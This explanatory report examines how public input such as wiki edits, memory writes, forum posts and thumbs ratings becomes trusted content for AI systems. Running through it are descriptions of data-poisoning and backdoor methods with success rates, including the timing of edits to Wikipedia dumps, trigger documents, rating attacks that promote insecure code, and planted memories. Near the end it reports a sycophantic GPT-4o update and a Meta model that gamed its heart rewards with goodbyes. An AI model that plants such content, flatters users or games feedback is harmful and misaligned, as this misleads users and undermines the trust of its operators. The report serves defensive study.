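# Public user input as ground truth for AI systems: why unvetted writes are restricted

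## What a ground-truth store is and what it means to write to one

A ground-truth store is content that an AI system treats as true without checking it again. It can be a database of facts, a set of training examples, an assistant's saved notes from earlier conversations, or web pages the system looks up to answer questions. Members of the public can change many of these stores, sometimes without noticing. The system's operator has to decide whether these changes take effect immediately or only after someone reviews them.

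Suppose a city transport authority runs an assistant for passengers, and the assistant answers from 10,000 reference entries on stops, fares, lifts and timetables. The entry for the Harbour Street stop gives the last weekday tram as 00:40. A passenger tells the assistant that the last tram left at 00:10 and she had to walk home. She may well be right, because the timetable could have changed on Monday without anyone updating the entry. But the 00:40 may have broken down that night, or she may have been at a different stop, and her message doesn't show which explanation is correct. If the software overwrites the entry as soon as she sends the message, everyone who asks about the last weekday tram from Harbour Street will be told 00:10 until somebody changes it back.

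### Two meanings of "ground truth"

In machine learning, "ground truth" usually refers to labels. A model in training makes a prediction about an example, compares it with the correct answer and adjusts itself. TDWI's *What Is Ground Truth?* (2026), an introductory article, explains that these correct answers are the ground truth. For a photo, the label might be "cat".

Definitions of ground truth differ on how closely a label has to match the facts. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines it as reality. For a model that predicts whether a student will graduate within six years, the ground truth is whether the student did. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, as reproduced in the *ground truth* entry of the Estonian glossary AKIT, defines it as the value attached to an item of labelled data, and adds that the term does not imply that this value consistently matches the real one.

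People who build finished systems also use the phrase for the reference material that a system answers from. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, a study of software that writes medical reports, Kearns (2026) notes that knowledge bases often supply the "ground truth" in medical applications. Alaie, Vallgren and Sandberg (2026) use the term in much the same way in *Ground Truth Heterogeneity*, which describes a chatbot in a countywide Swedish healthcare organisation. The chatbot's ground truth was difficult to construct, mainly because knowledge practices varied so much across the organisation.

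From here on, this report uses the second meaning in a broad sense that includes training data, since a trained model answers from what it learned without checking the source. The ISO caveat still applies. "Ground truth" describes the role that content plays, so 00:40 is ground truth for the transport assistant whether or not a tram comes.

### Where the trusted content sits

A language model stores a good deal of factual knowledge in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, connected such a model to a searchable index of Wikipedia so that it could draw on both its parameters and the index. In the lookup step, called retrieval, the system finds documents when a question is asked and gives them to the model as material for its answer. The effect of a public change to a piece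 of content depends largely on whether that content is stored inside or outside the parameters.

The transport authority's 10,000 entries are the simplest case, a reference database outside the model. A passenger could change an entry directly with an edit button, or indirectly through a correction form that someone else acts on. Changes take effect quickly because a retrieval system can take in new information by updating its index, without retraining the model. *ExpertRAG* (2025) lists this among the main advantages of the design. If the authority keeps old versions, it can also undo a bad change quickly with a rollback, which restores the store to an earlier state.

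Training data behaves differently. Developers collect user-generated content, meaning text that members of the public post on sites they do not own, such as forum comments and wiki edits. They may also collect ratings of the assistant's answers for preference tuning, which is further training that makes a model more likely to give answers people rated well. Either kind of input normally has no effect until the next training run, and after that it is hard to remove. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) describes the trade-off in terms of "direct writability": once a designer compresses knowledge into parameters, revising a fact requires retraining the model or rebuilding the component that holds it. In systems that learn continuously, the delay before input takes effect shrinks to hours. The US standards agency NIST (2025) cites Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that updated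 itself from its conversations. Users corrupted it in less than a day, and Microsoft took it down.

Memory is the set of notes an assistant keeps between conversations, and members of the public can write to it by talking to the assistant. If the passenger's assistant saves "last tram from Harbour Street is 00:10", the note can affect her next conversation. It can also affect other users' conversations if they all share one memory rather than each having their own. A document that a user asks the assistant to read can also add to its memory. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that text planted in outside content made assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, store invented facts about the user, which they could later use after the original text was gone.

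An assistant can also retrieve pages that its operator does not own. Suppose the transport assistant searches the web, and the passenger complains on a local forum instead. Her comment can appear in answers as soon as the search index includes it. The authority can block the forum as a source, but it cannot correct the comment.

| Store | How public input gets in | Delay before answers change | Who gets the changed answers | Undoing a bad change |
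|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference database | Direct edits, or corrections that someone applies | Seconds to hours | Everyone who asks about that entry | Easy with saved versions |
| Training data | Collected posts and ratings | Usually until the next training run; hours where the model learns continuously | Potentially every user of the new model | Hard; often means retraining |
| Memory | Conversations, and documents the assistant reads | Often the next conversation | One user, or everyone who shares the memory | Deleting the note, once someone finds it |
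| Retrieved pages | Posts, comments and edits on other sites | Until the search index catches up | Anyone whose question brings up the page | The site can correct it; the operator can only exclude it |

Because of these differences, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, call the word "poisoning" insufficient on its own. The repair depends on which store received the bad content. They note that some incidents call for deleting or quarantining memories, while others require retraining or withdrawing a model.

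### Why a write differs from a question

A write is any act that changes what the store holds, such as editing an entry, posting a comment, rating an answer or talking to an assistant that remembers. Asking a question only reads from the store. Someone can ask the transport assistant a misleading question ("since the last tram is at 01:30, which platform do I want?") and get a misleading answer. That is a fault, but it affects only the asker, because the assistant still uses the same 10,000 entries to answer the next passenger.

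A false entry keeps producing false answers. Roughly, the number of answers it affects is

$$N = r \cdot p \cdot t$$

where $r$ is the number of relevant questions per day, $p$ is the share of those questions for which the system actually uses the entry, and $t$ is the number of days before someone fixes it. With invented but unremarkable figures for Harbour Street (40 questions a day, 90% of them drawing on the entry, two weeks until a correction), one wrong time reaches about 500 answers. The misleading question reached one.

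The factor $p$ can be well below 1, which affects how alarming the attack literature should look. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tested planted content in several memory systems, first with no prior history and then after filling the memories with ordinary conversation. Planted content entered the filled memories about as easily as the empty ones, with insertion succeeding more than 95% of the time in four systems and less than half the time in a fifth, Mem0. But it affected behaviour less often in every system because it had to compete with other content that could be retrieved. Even so, attacks on one system, Memora, still took effect in about 45% of the test runs. Such competition protects less against a wrong entry about a single tram stop than against a planted memory, since the reference database presumably holds just one entry on that stop's last tram.

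The system is also unlikely to catch the false entry later. *AgentCanary* (2026) tested twelve models running as agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) and found most of them highly vulnerable to contaminated memory. It attributes this to many agents trusting whatever they retrieve from memory without checking it again. Agents that resist misleading questions don't reliably resist false writes. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) separates attacks that work within one request from attacks that plant content in one interaction and take effect in a later one, possibly when a user makes an innocent request. Agents that mostly withstood attacks within a single interaction remained vulnerable to the delayed kind.

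The two acts also call for different defences. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list measures such as rate limits and output filters for someone who can only send prompts and read replies. For someone who controls content the system will later retrieve, they list labels showing where content came from and lists of permitted sources. One person can do both. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang give the example of an attacker who begins as an ordinary user, alters a public web page and waits for the system to retrieve it.

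In practice, a question and a write can be hard to tell apart. A passenger who types "the last tram is at 00:10, isn't it?" has only asked a question unless the assistant saves the conversation, which makes her message a write. She cannot tell from the chat window whether it was saved, and she may not know that the distinction exists.

### Mistakes, vandalism, promotion and poisoning

People submit wrong content for several reasons, most of which probably involve no ill will. The passenger who mistook a breakdown for a timetable change made an honest error, as does one who correctly reports Sunday's timetable on a Monday. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use "passive contamination" for the outdated facts and biased sources that get into training data by accident, and honest errors in a database are much the same.

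Vandalism is deliberate but aims only at damage or amusement, as when someone renames Harbour Street after a friend. It is often easy to spot because vandals rarely try to be plausible. Promotion is harder to spot. A taxi firm that wants customers might add "trams here are unreliable at night, most people book a cab" to the entry, and the sentence might be partly true. The firm might also make its view look like a consensus by using Sybil accounts, which are many accounts that one person or group runs to look like independent people.

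Data poisoning means deliberately placing false or harmful content where an AI system will learn from it or consult it. Targeted poisoning aims to change a particular answer and leaves the system otherwise working normally, so routine tests may miss it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes attacks that need only a few bad items in a retrieval database, and others that add a small set of bad examples to the preference data used to train a model. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) gives an everyday setting for the retrieval attack, a company support portal that answers employees' questions from internal documentation.

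It is less clear how well this works in a real application, but Kearns reports one measurement from the medical report system. Attackers who could write to the knowledge base planted instructions in records that the search step would return. They succeeded in 31% of trials against the original design and 10% against a redesign with tighter permissions. The redesign did best against attempts to extract data or misuse tools. Of the 35 attacks that still succeeded, 32 changed the reported Covid-19 diagnosis. Narrower permissions could not prevent this because the system had to read the records and state a diagnosis, and an altered report looks like a normal one. The tram assistant has the same weakness, since it can still quote a false departure time even if quoting times is all it can do.

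NIST says that poisoning attacks are hard to mount in the real world because they require control over the training process, so there is a reasonable case that the danger is overstated. But the three exceptions it documents all kept updating from whatever outsiders sent them, which gave attackers the access that NIST describes as hard to get. These were Tay; Google's Gmail spam filter, which attackers tried to retrain by sending millions of emails; and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, which received altered samples of one ransomware family until it misclassified that family.

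These categories describe people's motives, which the operator can't see in the content. "Last tram 00:10" reads the same whether it comes from a confused tourist or a rival taxi firm. Provenance helps, because it records who supplied a piece of content, when, and on what evidence. A photograph of the new timetable at the stop is worth checking because it could confirm the time. It is also worth checking forty accounts that all appeared yesterday and report the same time, since they may be coordinated.

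### Proposing a change and committing it

An unvetted write is one that takes effect before any person, group or program has judged it. The usual alternative splits the write into a proposal to change the store and a commit that makes the change. The approval path between them consists of the steps a proposal goes through and whoever or whatever makes the decision.

In the transport example, the passenger's message would create a proposal containing the Harbour Street entry, the old time, the new time and her account of the night. A clerk compares it with the depot's current timetable. If the timetable shows 00:10, the clerk commits that time and the system keeps 00:40 in the entry's history so the change can be rolled back. If the 00:40 service had only broken down, the clerk leaves the entry unchanged. A group of other users or an AI model can also make this decision instead of a clerk.

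An authority that restricts writes can still listen to the public, and refusing to do so would be a mistake on the usual understanding of data integrity. Schneier on Security's *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, a 2025 essay on computer security, counts protection against tampering as only one part of integrity. Data also has to be accurate when it is collected, and people need a reliable way to correct it when it is wrong. If passengers can neither alter a transit database nor report its errors, it is protected from their tampering but may keep directing people to a stop where no tram will come. People who favor letting the public write directly point to failures like this one, while the case against begins with the 500 wrong answers.

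The split protects only the store it is applied to. Kearns recommends controls that keep users from interacting directly with an assistant's knowledge base, but notes that attackers can still poison one that its operator builds from outside or untrusted sources. If the transport assistant also reads the local forum, a comment posted there reaches it without going through the clerk.

The line between holding a proposal and acting on it is not always clear, either. While the clerk is checking, the authority might attach a note to the Harbour Street entry saying "a passenger reports an earlier last tram; not yet confirmed". The note would help somebody planning to catch the 00:40, but it is also a small unvetted write, because it changes what later passengers read. A taxi firm could get such notes attached to entries across the network in an afternoon.

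## Wikipedia: anyone may edit, and AI systems train on the copies

Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia's articles directly, and on most pages an edit goes live as soon as the editor saves it, so most edits are unvetted writes. This works tolerably well for readers because other editors remove most vandalism quickly. It is a bigger problem for AI developers, who train on copies of the encyclopedia, because a copy keeps whatever was on the page when it was made, including vandalism that editors later remove.

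### How Wikipedia checks edits

Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of an article, so anyone who notices a bad edit can undo it. Volunteers check a list of recent changes, and registered users can add pages to a watchlist. Readers find some vandalism by accident. Bots handle many of the obvious cases. The best known, ClueBot NG, has used machine learning since 2010 to identify vandalism and revert it without waiting for a human. According to a 2013 estimate, vandalism would stay up twice as long on average without the bot.

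Before an edit is published, a filter checks it for patterns common in vandalism. Administrators can also protect pages that attract trouble. Semi-protection limits editing to accounts that are at least four days old and have made ten edits. The next level requires thirty days and 500 edits, and full protection allows only administrators to edit. These restrictions depend on the account rather than the content of the edit, so a patient vandal can get past semi-protection within a week.

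The best available estimates of how long bad Wikipedia edits last come from Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They used edit comments to identify reversions on English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022, and took the time since the preceding edit as the time the bad edit had lasted. About half of the reversions came within five minutes, but 32% took more than an hour and roughly 10% took more than a day. The average was 2.5 hours.

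These figures probably make Wikipedia look a little faster at reverting vandalism than it is. If the vandalism was older than the last edit, the method underestimated how long it had lasted. The method also left out every bad edit that nobody reverted.

### The dispute over holding edits to biographies

In May 2005 someone added false and defamatory claims to the Wikipedia biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler, and they stayed there until September. Two other reference sites, Answers.com and Reference.com, took their text directly from Wikipedia and kept showing the claims for three weeks after Wikipedia corrected its page. The English edition of Wikipedia began to require an account to create new articles, but the requirement did not apply to editing existing ones.

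The argument resumed in January 2009, when vandals edited the pages of US senators Robert Byrd and Edward Kennedy to say that they had died. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, urged the site to adopt Flagged Revisions, a software extension that hides recent changes from ordinary readers until an editor with special permissions approves them. In a poll, 80% of users were in favour, and in August 2009 Wikipedia announced that it would apply the system to articles about living people. Journalists pointed out that this would divide editors into a trusted class and everyone else, and some bloggers called it a failure of the philosophy behind the site. The chairman of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, said that there was now less tolerance for inaccurate articles.

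The English edition never fully adopted Flagged Revisions. It began a two-month trial of a version called pending changes in June 2010, removed the feature from all articles after a discussion in May 2011, and decided in 2012 to bring it back. By 2021, few biographies of living people used pending changes, and nobody was maintaining the software. The German edition had put all its articles under Flagged Revisions by 2009.

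There is little good evidence on how these two large editions compare, though their different policies should make the comparison useful. Carlini and colleagues measured many other language editions but couldn't get the German data for their period. Reversal times wouldn't settle the matter anyway, because a queued edit does most readers no harm. A better comparison would count the false statements that reach readers in each edition and the good edits that the queue delays or discourages.

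### Why quick reversal does not protect a copy

A system that reads the live Wikipedia page stops repeating vandalism once editors correct the page. In November 2018, a vandal replaced the main picture on Donald Trump's article with an obscene one, and Apple's assistant Siri briefly showed it in answers about him. Restoring the article presumably fixed Siri's answers too.

Training data usually has no link back to the page. Wikipedia doesn't allow people to crawl the live site for a full copy, and instead publishes regular snapshots, called dumps, for download. If an article contains a false sentence for only five minutes and a dump copies it then, the sentence stays in that dump and in any dataset built from it.

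A vandal who edits at a random moment will rarely get the edit copied into a dump before it is reverted. Carlini and colleagues studied whether an attacker could time an edit to achieve this, which they call frontrunning. At the time of the study, English Wikipedia produced a dump twice a month. Each took nearly a day and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could usually use public records of past dumps to predict when the next one would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes. Because the true copying times were uncertain, they assumed that an attacker could predict them to within an hour, and about a third of reversions take longer than that.

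They then estimated the chance that one well-timed edit would be on the page when it was copied. An edit fails if it is made after the copy or if an editor reverts it before then. Averaged over all articles, with cautious assumptions at each step, the chance was 6.5%. The paper therefore describes 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents as open to poisoning, but the figure is roughly the share that someone would get through by trying every article once, not a fixed set of vulnerable pages. Limits on editing speed and bans on IP addresses would stop anyone long before they had tried every article, as the paper acknowledges, but someone who cares about a single article can keep trying.

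Smaller editions were often more exposed, mostly because a shorter dump is easier to predict. Of the 35 other languages in the analysis, 22 had a higher rate than English. The median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Multilingual training sets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

The researchers only took measurements. They did not edit Wikipedia, because they thought planting bad edits to time the response would be unethical, and they did not train a language model on an altered dump.

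They proposed two fixes. Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep a bad edit alive for the whole run. If editors take a time $\Delta$ to catch a bad edit and the dump takes a time $T$, the share of articles this protects is about

$$1 - \frac{\Delta}{T}$$

With 2.5 hours and 24 hours, that comes to roughly 90%. Wikimedia could also hold each finished dump for a day and apply any reversions that trusted editors made in the meantime. By the timings above, this would catch about 90% of the edits that editors eventually revert, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. The second fix seems more attractive because it adds an approval path to the copy without changing open editing on the site. Both fixes are weaker on pages that few people watch, and neither catches a false edit that looks fine to the editors.

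Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out. It is unclear whether it has changed the dumps since then. Dataset makers responded to a different attack in the same paper, on image collections that list web addresses without storing the pictures. Anyone who buys a lapsed domain can replace the pictures on it. Six collections now publish a hash for each image, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes. Checking hashes also discards many images. In one collection from 2018, 2.9 million of 3.3 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched. Three collections that came out after the paper's first release had no hashes. Hashes wouldn't solve the Wikipedia problem, because if a dump already contains a bad edit when it is hashed, the hash will still match.

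Fixing the dumps also would not protect copies that people make in other ways. Wikimedia attributes 35% of its page views to bots that crawl all of its projects. Some of these bots may be looking up an answer for a user, but any that collect training text will pick up bad edits by chance.

### How much poisoned text it takes

Wikipedia used to make up a much larger share of language models' training data. According to Carlini and colleagues, it supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later and broader dataset. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent training set. If an attacker poisoned 6.5% of those Wikipedia documents, about 0.004% of the training set would be affected. Such a small share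 would be reassuring only if the effect of poisoned text depended on its share of the data.

For at least one kind of attack, the number of poisoned documents needed does not grow much with the size of the model and its training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more text for the larger models, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish to each training set. The attack succeeded if the model wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then wrote gibberish.

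The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this made no visible difference. The researchers got similar results with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and when they poisoned the data for a later stage of training. So the success of this type of attack seems to depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

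It doesn't follow that Wikipedia dumps are an easy way in. At a 6.5% success rate, getting 250 documents into one dump would take nearly 4,000 edits, each visible in a public history. The documents in the experiment were also largely random text, which is what patrollers and bots find most easily. Graf and colleagues studied a less conspicuous route, comments on ordinary websites. They simulated the comments in saved pages, without posting any, and multiplied the chances of getting through each stage:

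$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

The first number is the share of pages that had comments, the second is the share of planted comments that survived text extraction, and the third is the share that then passed the dataset's filters. At the overall rate of 0.13%, planted comments would end up in more documents across a web-scale crawl than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the planted behaviour would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They did find that continued training on clean text weakened the language-switching trigger. They also left open whether more complicated behaviours need more documents.

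Later work suggests that more complex behaviours may require a larger share of poisoned text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes an experiment that planted a more complex behaviour, intended for models that act as agents. When poisoned text made up 0.01% or 0.0005% of the training data, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after later training. Both rates are higher than the rate that was enough to produce gibberish in the 13-billion-parameter model. The experiment used one training run per setting, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

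Ordinary vandalism has no trigger, and its effect on a model's general quality does depend on the share of bad text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained on corrupted text with matching models trained on clean text. They measured how much worse the corrupted models became at predicting clean text, and found that the relative loss $\Delta$ roughly followed

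$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the corrupted share and $C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the results. Simple theory gives $a = 2$, so that halving the corrupted share would cut the damage to a quarter. The fitted value wasn't a whole number, and it shifted with model size and training time. Either way the damage shrinks as the clean text grows, so scattered vandalism probably matters little to a very large model's overall quality.

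### A planted trigger is not a planted fact

A trigger phrase hardly ever appears in normal text, so the model learns about it almost entirely from the 250 documents. But a false claim about a well-known person competes with every true statement about that person in the training data, and it has to appear in answers to ordinary questions without a trigger. The near-constant result therefore doesn't mean that 250 documents can make a model repeat any claim their author chooses.

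Direct tests of false facts give weaker effects. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on documents asserting 40 false facts. The model's rate of belief was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100, and only 0.32 with 500. Graf and colleagues planted preferences between rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. These clearly shifted the raw models, but training the models to follow instructions then removed most of the effect. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of it, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Models in public use are far larger, and it's a guess that the trend continues to their size.

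Plausible falsehoods can be harder to remove from training data than gibberish. Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. Warning labels may not help much either. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on documents that carried clear notices that they were false. The notices reduced belief in outlandish claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones, even though the models could easily identify the documents as false when asked. If that holds generally, a "not yet confirmed" note like the one on the Harbour Street entry would give little protection once the entry became training data.

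False facts can also be hard to find after training. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false documents, then tested them with direct factual questions and with a game that required choices based on the same facts. For some facts, the models passed the direct test, but their choices in the game still shifted towards the false answer. A developer who checks for poisoning by asking the model direct questions could miss this.

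A false fact presumably has more influence on a model when there is less other text about the subject. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continues a model's training on a mix of true and false versions of the same facts, with the false versions making up between 10% and 100% of the mix. One altered Wikipedia article would be far less than 10% of the text about a famous person, but it could be close to 100% of the text about an obscure medieval mine, since almost nothing else may have been written about it.

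### The Zhemao hoaxes

Between 2012 and 2022, a Chinese Wikipedia editor who used the name Zhemao wrote more than 200 connected articles on invented episodes of medieval Russian history. One described the soil and refining methods of a silver mine at Kashin, a real town that had no silver mine. Her longest article, nearly the length of a novel, covered three Tatar uprisings that never happened.

The articles passed because editors checked that sources were present and that the text wasn't obviously plagiarised, but didn't usually check whether an obscure Russian source supported the sentence that cited it. Some of the writer's references were to editions or pages that don't exist. She claimed a doctorate from Moscow State University and backed her own edits with at least four Sybil accounts. In early 2022 a veteran editor gave her an award for her work.

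A novelist known as Yifan exposed the hoaxes in June 2022. He had read about the mine while researching a book and noticed that the Russian Wikipedia's articles on the same subjects were much shorter or missing. Zhemao then apologised and admitted that she had no advanced degree and couldn't read Russian fluently. She had filled gaps in machine translations with her own inventions, then written more articles to support the earlier ones. Volunteers deleted most of the hoaxes within the month, but they had over 300 articles to go through and were still checking a month later.

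None of the fixes for the dumps would have caught this. A one-day delay makes no difference to an article that stays up for years, and Chinese Wikipedia dumps from that decade would have included her articles without any careful timing on her part. It is unknown whether any language model learned about the Kashin mine from those dumps.

Flagged Revisions might not have stopped her either. A reviewer who holds an edit still has to decide what to check, and a long, well-formatted article by a respected editor doesn't look like vandalism. One of her articles, on the Soviet deportation of Chinese people, went through the vetting for "featured" status, which Wikipedia reserves for its best work. Other volunteers then translated it for the English, Arabic and Russian editions.

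## Thumbs up and thumbs down: user ratings as training data

A thumbs up under a chatbot's answer is a write if the operator uses it for preference tuning, even though the user adds no text, unlike Zhemao, who could put any claim she liked into Wikipedia because she wrote her own articles. In experiments on small models, malicious ratings changed which claims the models picked as true, but the false claims rarely came up in answers to open questions. Honest ratings can cause trouble too. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because it flattered users, and the company thinks ratings contributed.

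### How a click reaches the model

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on the heart emoji that users of its chatbot can attach to an answer. Each record held the answer, the user's prompt, up to ten turns of earlier conversation, and a 1 or a 0 for whether the user had left a heart. Only about one message in a thousand got one. The team selected a million records so that 10% had hearts, and used them to train a reward model, a second model that scored answers by estimating the chance that a user would leave a heart.

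The chatbot then wrote four answers to each prompt and was trained to favour the one that scored best. Two other reward models, trained on data from paid annotators, scored helpfulness and safety.

A developer can also skip the reward model and train on the ratings directly. For each rated answer, the training program tracks

$$g = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})}$$

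where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the model gave this answer before training and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the probability now. At the start $g$ is zero. A thumbs up pushes it above zero and a thumbs down pushes it below, while a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far overall. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is true.

*BlenderBot 3* (2022), which introduced a chatbot that Meta opened to the public, describes retraining in large batches. The wait between batches gives an operator time to inspect the ratings before they affect the model. Han and colleagues, however, left most of their data unfiltered, including the adversarial examples. They had noticed that users seldom left hearts on refusals, even when refusing was right, but filtering out the records with this pattern brought little benefit. They relied on the safety reward model to compensate.

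The wait before user feedback affects a model may also be getting shorter. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the coding-tool company Cursor releases a version of its model to users, collects their responses as reward signals and uses them to train the next version.

### Why ratings seemed safe

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) lists three reasons developers had to think that user ratings were a low-risk source of training data. One person's ratings would be outweighed by everyone else's. Preference tuning seemed to affect a model's tone, style and readiness to refuse, but not its knowledge of facts. And users could only react to what the model had written, so they couldn't insert their own text. The researchers designed an attack to test these assumptions.

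The restriction on inserting text was fairly weak, because users write the prompts and a prompt can largely determine the answer. The attacker's prompts led the model to give either a true statement or a false one, more or less at random. The attacker then upvoted the false statement and downvoted the true one. The randomness matters because an attacker can't upvote a false statement that the model never produces, and upvoting one that it always produces has little effect. GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time, and two open models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, gave it 47% and 68% of the time.

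For the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated examples, 10% of which they created to imitate the attacker's ratings. The rest came from a public collection of preference data. In one experiment, the attacker promoted a claim about an invented animal. The researchers then asked the model to choose between a statement describing the animal and one saying that no such animal existed. The model chose the false description 5% of the time before the attack and 51% of the time afterwards. The latter figure rose to 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included a plain question about the animal.

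Random guessing between two options would give 50%, so the 51% suggests the model was no longer doing better than chance, while 65% is a moderate preference for the false answer. Both are large increases from 5%.

Preference tuning can change what a model treats as fact much more thoroughly than this. When the researchers put false answers with good ratings directly into the training data, which an ordinary user couldn't do, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on a short test of general knowledge barely moved, from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the problem.

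The researchers used false financial news, such as a stock-market fall that hadn't happened, to test whether clean ratings would dilute malicious ones. The untouched model already chose the false version 34% of the time, probably because small models tend to make things up about the markets. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 clean ones, the rate rose to 73%. As with Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents, the number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the malicious ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings are mostly about other things and don't counteract them.

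If they are right, dilution should work better for popular questions, since honest users will also rate answers to them. It is unclear how far the result extends to a large chatbot, because the test stopped at 10,000 clean ratings and a service with millions of users could collect far more.

### Where the attack was weak

People seldom ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented animal or the false news, the model usually answered from its earlier training, even when 40% of the 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, the false claim appeared in 16% of answers. No operator should let an attacker supply half of all ratings, so this looks like a weak way to implant false facts.

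The attack worked better on computer code. The researchers promoted code that switches off the check that a program is connected to the genuine website, which lets an eavesdropper read or alter the traffic. When 200 of the 2,000 ratings were malicious, the insecure code appeared in 60% of the model's answers to open-ended coding tasks. The researchers think it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a fact that contradicts what it has learned. If so, ratings are more dangerous when the model can already produce the bad behaviour.

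The size of the effect also depends heavily on the training method. The results so far come from KTO, which learns from individual thumbs up and thumbs down ratings. When the researchers repeated the invented-animal experiment with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, the false claim appeared in 11% of multiple-choice trials and 5% of open-ended answers. The paper calls these effects comparable to the KTO results, which is hard to accept when those were 51% and 65%. It is slightly unclear whether the 11% is a total or an increase over the original model, but the effect is much smaller either way.

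*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also found limited effects with DPO. The researchers poisoned 10% of the preference pairs to make models express hostility to AI when a particular topic came up. The attack succeeded 30% of the time with one model, Pythia, and 7% with another, Qwen. The models learned to assign a higher probability to the poisoned answers, but this carried over only partly to what they wrote. The researchers poisoned the dataset directly rather than rating answers as users, so this is only indirect evidence about thumbs ratings.

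These experiments don't show that any commercial system is vulnerable. Hillel and colleagues used GPT-5 only to check that their prompts produced both kinds of answer, and didn't train it on any ratings. Companies may already have safeguards that outsiders can't see. One sensible safeguard would be to discard ratings from conversations in which the user dictated the answer, although this would also discard some honest ratings from people who had asked for help with their own text.

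### Honest ratings can mislead too

Suppose a passenger asks the transport assistant whether a tram still runs from Harbour Street at 00:40. The assistant says yes, and she clicks thumbs up before walking to the stop. Her rating is sincere, but she gave it before she could know whether the answer was right. Han and colleagues similarly noticed in their data that users left hearts on factual answers they perceived as correct, on encouraging messages, and on messages that ended a conversation warmly.

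Training on those hearts made Meta's model better at getting them. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the baseline. But its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and too many of its answers included a goodbye. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to get a heart, and the share of the model's answers containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In some conversations, every answer included a goodbye. A version that gave hearts a third of that weight received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, its helpfulness score fell by 4%, and the team saw no such repetition.

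OpenAI had a more serious version of this problem in a public release. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the 27th the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

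OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the sycophantic GPT‑4o update. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thought the user ratings probably made things worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The ratings were one suspected cause among several, and OpenAI published no experiment that separates them. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

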